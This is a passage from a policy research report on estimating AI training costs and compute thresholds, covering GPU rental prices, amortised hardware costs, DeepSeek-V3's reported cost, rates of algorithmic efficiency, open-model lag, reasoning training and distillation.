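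At 10 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would take 281 million chip-hours and cost about $770 million at the October price, four times as much as in the first row. So as developers move compute from pre-training to reasoning training, each operation they report will tend to cost more.

### Which price to use

Prices for the same chip vary even within one month. Completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while EconoTimes reports a median advertised price of $3.53. Nebius, a cloud company, had just raised its on-demand price to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At those three prices, the 70 million chip-hours cost $192 million, $248 million and $316 million. Nebius also raised its B200 price to $8.50, which would increase the cost of the 8-bit B200 run in the table from below $100 million to $131 million.

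Some listings are far cheaper. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* shows a B200 from $3.06 an hour, which would put the 16-bit run at $94 million. But the site's lowest prices can include spot offers, which a provider can withdraw at short notice, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of linked chips for weeks or months.

Price trackers also disagree about the trend. Silicon Data's B200 price rose roughly 10 to 20 per cent between January and August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 120 per cent rise since January, citing figures from another tracker, Ornn Data, that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published. The second report is somewhat later, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all.

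Large developers mostly pay prices that no tracker records. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter of 2026, it bought another $5 billion of short-term capacity, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A developer in that position could report different costs for the same training job, depending on which kind of capacity it used.

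These price changes also quickly make older estimates out of date. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP implies a price of about $1 per H100-hour at 40 per cent utilisation. At the October index price, the same run would cost about $19 million.

### Renting, owning and developing

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, compared three ways to estimate a model's cost. The simplest multiplies the chip-hours used in the final training run by a cloud rental price. They generally used the price for a three-year commitment, because they had requested quotes from cloud companies and found that customers can negotiate well below the list price.

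Renting is a poor description of a developer that owns its chips, since it still has them when the run ends. For these developers, Cottier and colleagues estimated amortised cost, the value that the hardware loses during the run, and added electricity. They assumed that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips appear. That matches the rate of improvement in computing per dollar that Heim and Koessler cite. The hardware part of the cost is then:

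hardware cost per chip-hour = value per chip at the start of training × 0.32 / 8,760

The 0.32 is the same yearly decline written as a continuous rate, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. For example, an Nvidia A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplied that by 1.66, and the network linking the servers by another 1.23, for a total of about $30,600. If training began a year after the purchase, the hardware would be worth about $22,200 and each chip-hour would cost about 82 cents. Electricity averaged 9 per cent of the combined cost.

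Cloud estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones on average. If that ratio still held in October 2026, an H100-hour would cost an owner about $1.37, and the 16-bit run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $96 million instead of $192 million. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical chips and fall on opposite sides of the spending threshold because one rents its chips and the other owns them.

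The ratio may well have changed. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips steadily lose value, but in 2026 even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. Andreessen Horowitz found rents between 9 and 143 per cent higher than they would be if chips lost their value evenly over six years. We can't tell from rental prices alone whether resale values held up too, but if they did, an owner's true hardware cost would be lower than the formula gives. But the method also leaves out the cost of the building and its staff. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at only 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

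The broadest of the three methods estimates development cost by adding experiments, failed runs, later training, testing and research staff. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models, because it takes a lot of work and requires a list of contributors. They estimated that total computing for a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence was thin:

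- The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added at least 14 per cent to the main run's compute.
- BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, used about 63 per cent of its compute on smaller models.
- The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.

Staff costs required even more guesswork. Cottier and colleagues counted the names on each research paper, assumed that a typical contributor worked about a fifth of full time on the model, and used a median of $330,000 a year for pay and benefits. Staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost counting company shares as pay, and 19 to 33 per cent without them. The estimates exclude the cost of acquiring data.

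For GPT-4, the choice of method changes the answer by a factor of about 20:

| What the estimate covers | Estimated cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million |
| Final run, cloud rental (at the average ratio of two to one) | about $80 million |
| Hardware for all development, amortised | $90 million |
| All development, including staff and energy | about $140–190 million |
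| Purchase of the hardware used for training | $800 million |

The $140–190 million range follows from hardware's share of full development cost, which was 47 to 64 per cent across the four models. A $100 million threshold would fall in the middle of the table, and whether GPT-4 exceeded it depends on which costs are counted.

Cottier and colleagues could check their methods against reported costs for only two models, both much smaller than GPT-4. For BLOOM's final run, their amortised estimate was $0.8 million and their cloud estimate was $2 million, while the project's budget implied about $1.2 million. For OPT-175B, the amortised estimate was $0.7 million and the cloud estimate was $1.5 million, while the figure from Meta's training log was $1.98 million. The amortised estimate was too low both times. For models trained on Nvidia-type chips, Cottier and colleagues put the true amortised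 cost at 0.3 to 4 times their estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million.

The cost of Google's models is even harder to estimate, because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't sell them. Cottier and colleagues valued one TPU version at $2,200 per chip based on its likely manufacturing cost and $12,100 based on the price of comparable Nvidia chips, and used a figure in between.

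### How fast the cost has grown

The methods give different costs for individual models but similar growth rates. Cottier and colleagues selected 41 models released up to the end of 2023 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The amortised cost of a final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent range of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud prices, the growth was 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPU chips raised the rate to about threefold, so the uncertain prices of those chips affect the result. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

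GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, roughly fits the trend. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the size of its chip cluster, the length of the training run and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives $130 million, the high ends $1.2 billion and the middle values about $390 million. Extending the 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4 to early 2025 gives an amortised cost of about $220 million, or about $440 million at cloud prices.

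Renting the chips to train Grok 4, the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have cost about $700 million at $2 per chip per hour and 40 per cent utilisation. Its developer, xAI, probably paid less per hour if it used its own chips, but more per operation if a large part of the run was reasoning training.

Public evidence about spending in 2026 mostly covers whole companies. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. He estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are not a measure of training costs alone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic used at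 least $5.9 billion of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier.

That is twice the yearly growth rate Cottier and colleagues found for final runs, so a company's research spending can grow much faster than the long-run trend in the cost of a single run. But this compares one company over one year with the whole frontier over eight, so it doesn't prove that final runs are becoming a smaller part of research.

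### The final run's share of research spending

Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. According to press reports, documents that OpenAI shared with investors listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. Final runs came to roughly $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5. Without the doubling, their share would be about 12 per cent instead of 9.6, so the assumption hardly affects the conclusion. A bigger concern is that the documents dated from September 2024 and used projections for the last months of the year.

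The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models write), basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu later found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
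|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The disclosures provide only the totals, so Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's total covers only computing services it bought from others, so its true share is probably lower than the table shows.

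These shares also measure money, not operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A final run that takes 10 per cent of the research budget may therefore account for noticeably more than 10 per cent of the FLOP.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's total computing is about 2.2 times that of its final run, which would make the final run's share about 45 per cent. They tried to count only work towards a particular model, whereas Denain and Wu's share of 10 per cent is based on everything a company's researchers did, including projects that led nowhere or may help some later model. With a final run of about $390 million, GPT-4.5's computing would come to roughly $860 million on the first basis and $4 billion on the second. A developer that had to report the cost of developing GPT-4.5 could choose almost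 any figure in between, depending on how it divided shared research among its models. Rules on what to count could narrow that choice.

Denain and Wu considered whether companies that trail the frontier spend a larger share on final training runs, since they can copy methods that others have tested. MiniMax's spending fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

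Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing did not provide a fourth such figure. Tom's Hardware reports that the company runs all its work on one pool of computing and doesn't explain how it divides that pool among training, research and customers. If Anthropic's final runs took 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of its research computing, as at the other three companies, they would have cost about $570 million to $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That range covers all its models together, and the filing doesn't show whether Anthropic's share resembles the others'.

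### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million figure

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as much more expensive American ones, and reported that training it had cost $5.576 million. This is the best-known training cost of recent years and one of the smallest. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covered pre-training, post-training, and a stage between them that taught the model to handle longer texts. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also left out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips.

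Within those limits, the figure is believable. The standard formula puts V3's pre-training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the reported chip-hours gives about 33 per cent of the H800's 16-bit speed, which is within the range of utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. An outsider who knew only the model's compute and used Denain and Wu's full ranges for utilisation and price would have estimated a cost between about $4 million and $19 million.

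Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call the figure misleadingly low. They object mainly that DeepSeek improved V3 through distillation, training it on outputs from a stronger model, R1, and didn't count R1's cost. The objection is sound as a general warning, since a developer can leave out a teacher model's cost as easily as its compute.

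The objection that the cost figure leaves out the teacher's training is less convincing for V3 itself. DeepSeek built the teacher, R1, from V3's own base model, and the $5.6 million already covers that model's pre-training. DeepSeek later put R1's additional training at about $294,000. Even if that figure is also incomplete, the $5.6 million leaves out research, failed experiments and staff, which probably cost much more than R1's additional training.

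Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much more, but other developers' ratios allow a rough estimate. If developing V3 took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, the total would be $7 million to $22 million. If the final run made up the same share of research computing as at MiniMax, Z.ai or OpenAI, the total would be about $25 million, $45 million or $58 million, respectively. These totals exclude staff costs.

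The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. That figure covers equipment that DeepSeek could use for years and for many models, while the $6 million figure covers only V3's final run. The two can both be correct, although many news reports treated them as contradictory. The same distinction explains why GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million but its final run cost $40 million.

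Counting the omitted experiments would probably not have put V3 over a $100 million threshold, because every estimate of its computing cost is well below that. Only a measure of the company's total spending would clearly have put the model over it.

### Which figure follows compute

The cost of a final training run at a standard rental price is training compute multiplied by a few assumed constants. It therefore tracks compute closely, and a regulator learns little from it beyond the FLOP count. The amount a developer actually paid tracks compute less closely, because it also depends on the developer's contracts, which chips it uses and whether it rents or owns them.

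Full development cost comes closer to measuring the effort behind a model, and it includes spending that training compute misses. Casper and colleagues point out that human-written data is expensive but takes no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. Two developers with equal budgets could therefore report very different amounts of compute.

All outside estimates of a single model's cost have large errors. Even when outsiders know that a run used 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit format, Denain and Wu's ranges for pre-training utilisation and price allow a cost between about $120 million and $560 million. Inferring the compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does for many closed models, adds an average error of a factor of about two. Development cost is even more uncertain, because the ratio between a final run and everything else could plausibly be anywhere from about one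 to ten.

Spending is easier to measure for a whole company than for a single model. Once a developer lists its shares, anyone can read what it spent on computing in a given quarter, and auditors check its annual accounts. A regulator can therefore get a fairly exact number for the company's overall effort. But a law that applies to individual models requires dividing that total among them, which so far only the developers can do.

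## Estimating how fast the cost of a given capability falls

A threshold is a fixed number, but the compute and money a developer needs for any given capability fall from year to year, even as the most capable models keep getting more expensive. Both can happen at once because better methods get more capability from each operation. Suppose methods become three times as efficient in a year. A developer can then match last year's capability with a third of the compute, or use the same compute as before to train a model that would previously have needed three times as much.

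Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls training compute multiplied by this gain "effective compute". If the largest developers also use five times as much compute as the year before, roughly the recent pace, their effective compute grows fifteenfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 60 per cent of that growth and better methods for the rest. So added compute can account for most of the progress at the frontier even while last year's capability gets much cheaper.

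### Methods, hardware and trade secrets

Better methods reduce the number of operations a capability requires, so they erode thresholds in both FLOP and dollars. Cheaper hardware reduces the price of each operation, so it erodes only dollar thresholds. The hardware gain is fairly small, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites about 1.3-fold a year and the estimate that Heim and Koessler use works out to 1.4-fold. Hardware also doesn't get cheaper every year, since H100 rental prices rose by more than a third between January and October 2026.

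"Methods" includes data as well as algorithms. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large. Much of it probably came from better training data, including text generated by other models.

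Developers keep some methods private. Mertens and colleagues found that company-specific and shared techniques contributed about equally to making small models efficient. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that secrecy could substantially slow smaller developers in catching up, but that they would still close the gap in the long run if developers share some of their progress.

### The cheapest model that passes a fixed test

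The regression by Mertens and colleagues includes an effect for each release period, which measures shared progress. Dividing the effect for the last period (0.692) by the coefficient for compute (0.789) gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5. So matching a late-2024 score with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed for a given score fell roughly 3.4-fold a year.

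The regression places all of the gain behind that average before about early 2024, because the effect for the middle period was already 0.702. The result also depends on which models are in the sample. The same calculation gives 2.2-fold for the 122 models from major developers, but about 50-fold for the larger half of them. The 50-fold figure is so high partly because the compute coefficient for those models is low. If extra compute seems to add little capability, matching an improvement in methods takes a lot more compute.

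Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute that any model needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. Among major developers' models, it fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold, but they don't name the model or show the calculation. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the sample, these declines average about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

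The 50-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model from which Nvidia made Minitron 4B. Nvidia cut down a model with 15 billion parameters and retrained the result on 94 billion tokens. The standard formula gives 10^21.4 FLOP for the retraining alone. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, several times what Flan UL2 used. A small developer can use this method cheaply only if someone else has already paid to train the larger model.

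Fifteen per cent is also a very low bar. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten possible answers, so a model needs to get just under a quarter of them right to reach it. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, scored twice the 15 per cent threshold. A model that only just reaches the threshold is unlikely to be dangerous, and its falling cost is little guide to the cost of a model that can plan a cyberattack. Mertens and colleagues warn that efficiency gains lower costs for malicious users, but not necessarily the cost of the most advanced capabilities.

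The measured rate also depends on the level of performance chosen. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that better image-recognition algorithms had cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that this result depends on which level researchers choose. Early models can pass an easy test with a little more compute, so better methods appear to matter less. They might need an enormous amount to pass a hard test, in which case methods seem to explain almost all of the improvement. A rate measured at a low level of performance could therefore be too low for the capabilities that worry regulators.

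### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Anson Ho. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4-fold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The 3-fold estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers only pre-training and its data end before reasoning models appeared. It is also imprecise, as Epoch AI gives a 95 per cent range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold using updated data.

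In December 2025 Ho and colleagues used their combined benchmark scale to make a new estimate. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They measured k within three Llama families, whose members share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

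The estimate is very sensitive to k. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold, and using Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Including the uncertainty in each family widens the range to between 1-fold, meaning no progress, and 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

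The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average of the lines, rounded up to 60 in the title. The researcher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

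The MIRI analysis measures how quickly a follower can reach a level that someone else has already reached, whereas Ho and colleagues studied how much improved methods add at the frontier. Following is easier because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, can copy published techniques and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew had been trained on another model's outputs, but MIRI kept them because real followers train this way. MIRI's approach is more relevant to a regulator who wants to know how soon other developers could build a dangerous model.

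Its estimates are uncertain, though. The rates for individual score levels range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and none is based on more than eight models. Critics in the discussion of the analysis argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B used unusually large amounts of compute for their capabilities, which makes later models look too efficient. Excluding those two lowers the average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks or have been trained on some of the questions.

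Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. As a check, the MIRI researcher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed fell about 40-fold a year. But it reasons at length before answering, which makes it more expensive to run and offsets part of the saving in training. The two base models, which don't reason at length, scored about the same, so reasoning doesn't account for all of the saving.

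Epoch AI reviewed these and other estimates, and its best guess is 10-fold a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of the estimates, from an earlier paper by the article's author, assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could reduce that paper's growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

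### Evidence from prices

The price of running models gives a partly independent check. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the cost of running benchmarks on current and older models, and found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware. That left a fall of about 3-fold a year from better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives this figure as 3.22 for the science test GPQA Diamond, with a 90 per cent range of 1.54 to 6.75.

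Over the same period, the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. As with training, the cost rises at the frontier but falls for any fixed level of capability.

These prices are for using a model, not training it, so they can't settle how fast training costs fall. They do count every token a model produces, which matters because newer models use many more tokens per answer. The MIRI analysis found that the price per token at a fixed score fell about 82-fold a year, but the total price fell more slowly. It treats that slower fall as modest evidence that the 20- to 60-fold estimates are too high.

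### Do small developers gain as much?

Using a single yearly rate assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), also led by Hans Gundlach, challenges that assumption. As Epoch AI describes the experiments, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

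If that is right, large developers benefit most from new methods, and the cost of a fixed capability should fall more slowly as it gets lower, because each new method saves less in a smaller run. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for such an effect in data on existing models and found it negligible. Experiments can detect it better because they can hold everything else constant, but these were far smaller than any frontier training run.

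### How long $100 million lasts

With a constant yearly rate, the time for a cost to fall is:

years = log(old cost / new cost) / log(yearly factor)

The table applies this to a capability that costs $100 million in training compute today. It holds the price of each operation constant.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall | Time until it costs $10 million | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
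| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | about 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

Cheaper hardware would shorten these times. If hardware improved 1.3-fold a year, the first row's 2.1 years would become 1.7. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, combined the two effects and projected a thousandfold fall over five years, which is about the same annual rate. Rising rents would lengthen the times. With a 3-fold annual fall, the capability would cost $33 million after one year, but about $46 million if rents rose as much as H100 rents did in 2026.

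How long a threshold lasts also depends on how far it is below the leaders' spending. If a dangerous capability first appears in a $1 billion training run and the threshold is $100 million, followers stay above the threshold until the cost has fallen tenfold, which takes 2.1 years at the slowest rate in the table and 7 months at the fastest. If the capability first appears at $110 million, followers can fall below the same threshold after about a month, even at the slowest rate.

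### How soon others catch up

A falling cost makes it possible for others to catch up, but they may not do so immediately. One direct check is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Under a stricter test, which required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag was six months. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

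The true lag is probably longer than four months, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months.

The lag is similar for cyberattacks, a capability that regulators do worry about. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months. It also reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each,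 before users received the updates.

Epoch AI's compute estimates suggest that some followers spend far less than the leaders, which a short lag alone doesn't prove. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and scores 147.4 on the index, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than seven months later and scores 148.2. It used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or one eighty-sixth as much. Much of that difference probably reflects Grok 4's inefficiency, but Kimi K2.5 is still below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which matched older closed models in AISI's cyber tests, used an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but that estimate isn't accurate enough to be sure the model is below the threshold.

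### Whether thresholds expire

These figures support the argument that fixed thresholds go out of date. Within a few years, and perhaps within one, developers below the threshold can build models that only developers above it could build when legislators set it. Most users won't need to train a model at all. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use its capabilities without paying for the training, and AISI warns that the resulting risk of misuse is irreversible. For these users, how long open models take to match closed ones matters more than the 2.1 years or 7 months in the table.

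Supporters of thresholds reply that the largest spenders still reach new capabilities first, because they can apply the same improved methods to far more compute than other developers can. If new methods save more in large runs, their advantage is even greater. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to use them. CNAS likewise expects that only a few developers will have the most advanced systems at first, and that the capabilities may then spread rapidly. If so, a threshold can still serve its purpose by covering the first model with each new capability, even if it misses later ones.

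The reply is more convincing for companies than for individual models. GPT-5, for instance, outperformed GPT-4.5 after a smaller final training run, but the leading companies were still among the largest spenders overall. A threshold on a single training run can therefore miss a new capability even when its developer has a very large budget.

Catching the first model is also useful only if someone acts on the test results. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. On current estimates, defenders have about four to eight months.

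## Deciding what to count, and what no count captures

Falling costs weaken a threshold even if every developer counts compute the same way, and developers currently have considerable choice about what to count. The usual approximation, 6 × N × D, covers only pre-training. That omitted little when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute, according to a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Developers have since moved much more compute into later stages of training and into other models that produce or grade the training material.

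### Reasoning training

During reasoning training, a model writes out its working on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics or programming exercises. The developer's software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the approaches that led to correct answers more likely.

OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is an early example of how much this can add. OpenAI probably built it on GPT-4o, which scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 50 per cent on MATH Level 5. o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent at its high setting. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate that the extra training probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. In Denain's trend, GPQA Diamond scores rose 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, 10 per cent more pre-training would have added about half a point, and o1's 29-point gain would have taken roughly 260 times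 as much compute.

This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the training, because o1 also reasons for longer before it answers, and part of the gain comes from that extra computing at the time of use. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the effect within a single model. It scored 10 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the start of reasoning training and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate that this training used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. The true share may be lower, since the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1's additional training is about a twentieth of the reported cost of V3, the base model.

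Developers can count the compute used in reasoning training, because the training runs on their own chips and appears in their usage logs. But 6 × N × D doesn't work for this stage, because the model spends most of its time generating attempts. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while learning from that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

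Even a complete count gives every operation equal weight, although an operation used for reasoning training currently adds more capability than one used for pre-training. A regulator could give reasoning operations extra weight, but nobody knows how much. The benefit of reasoning training depends on the quality of the base model and of the feedback it receives, and researchers understand these interactions poorly.

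Reasoning training has grown quickly from a small base. According to Epoch AI, most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a stage that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute catches up in about half a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that this growth could last little more than another year, because tripling reasoning training would soon mean nearly tripling the whole training budget. If so, reasoning training now makes up a large part of the compute used to train leading models, but developers rarely publish the split, so outsiders can't say how large.

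### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Instead, it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on later training. If it spent the $2 million on the new reasoning methods instead, it could get the same overall performance from a model with $20 million of pre-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving on pre-training a rough estimate based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

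OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough suitable training problems, all of which matter more with a larger model. Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, which put OpenAI under pressure to release something soon, so it gave a smaller model as much reasoning training as it could. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary and thought the next flagship model would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

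OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run took less. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, so in this case a count of all development compute would match the models' order of capability, while a count of final runs alone would reverse it.

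### Distillation

A model in ordinary pre-training learns only which token came next in the text. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token, so it gets more information from each example. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 per cent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Large developers now distil models routinely because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from a much larger one, Behemoth.

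Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run the teacher to produce the probabilities, and train the student. A developer that distils its own model knows all three amounts, but one that uses another company's model may know only how much compute went into training the student.

Deciding whether to count the teacher's training is harder, because one teacher can serve many students. If the teacher's full training cost counts towards every student, a weak model that runs on a phone could exceed a threshold meant for frontier models. If it counts towards none, a developer can train a very large model, keep it private, and sell a slightly weaker copy that appears cheap to develop. Casper and colleagues criticised DeepSeek-V3's reported cost with this loophole in mind. New York's RAISE Act once had a clause on distilled models.

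### Synthetic data

Developers also train models on finished text from other models. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write much of the training material for its small model phi-4, and generating it took about 25 per cent of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind note that phi-4 is known for its unusually large share of synthetic data, so the figure for most models is probably lower.

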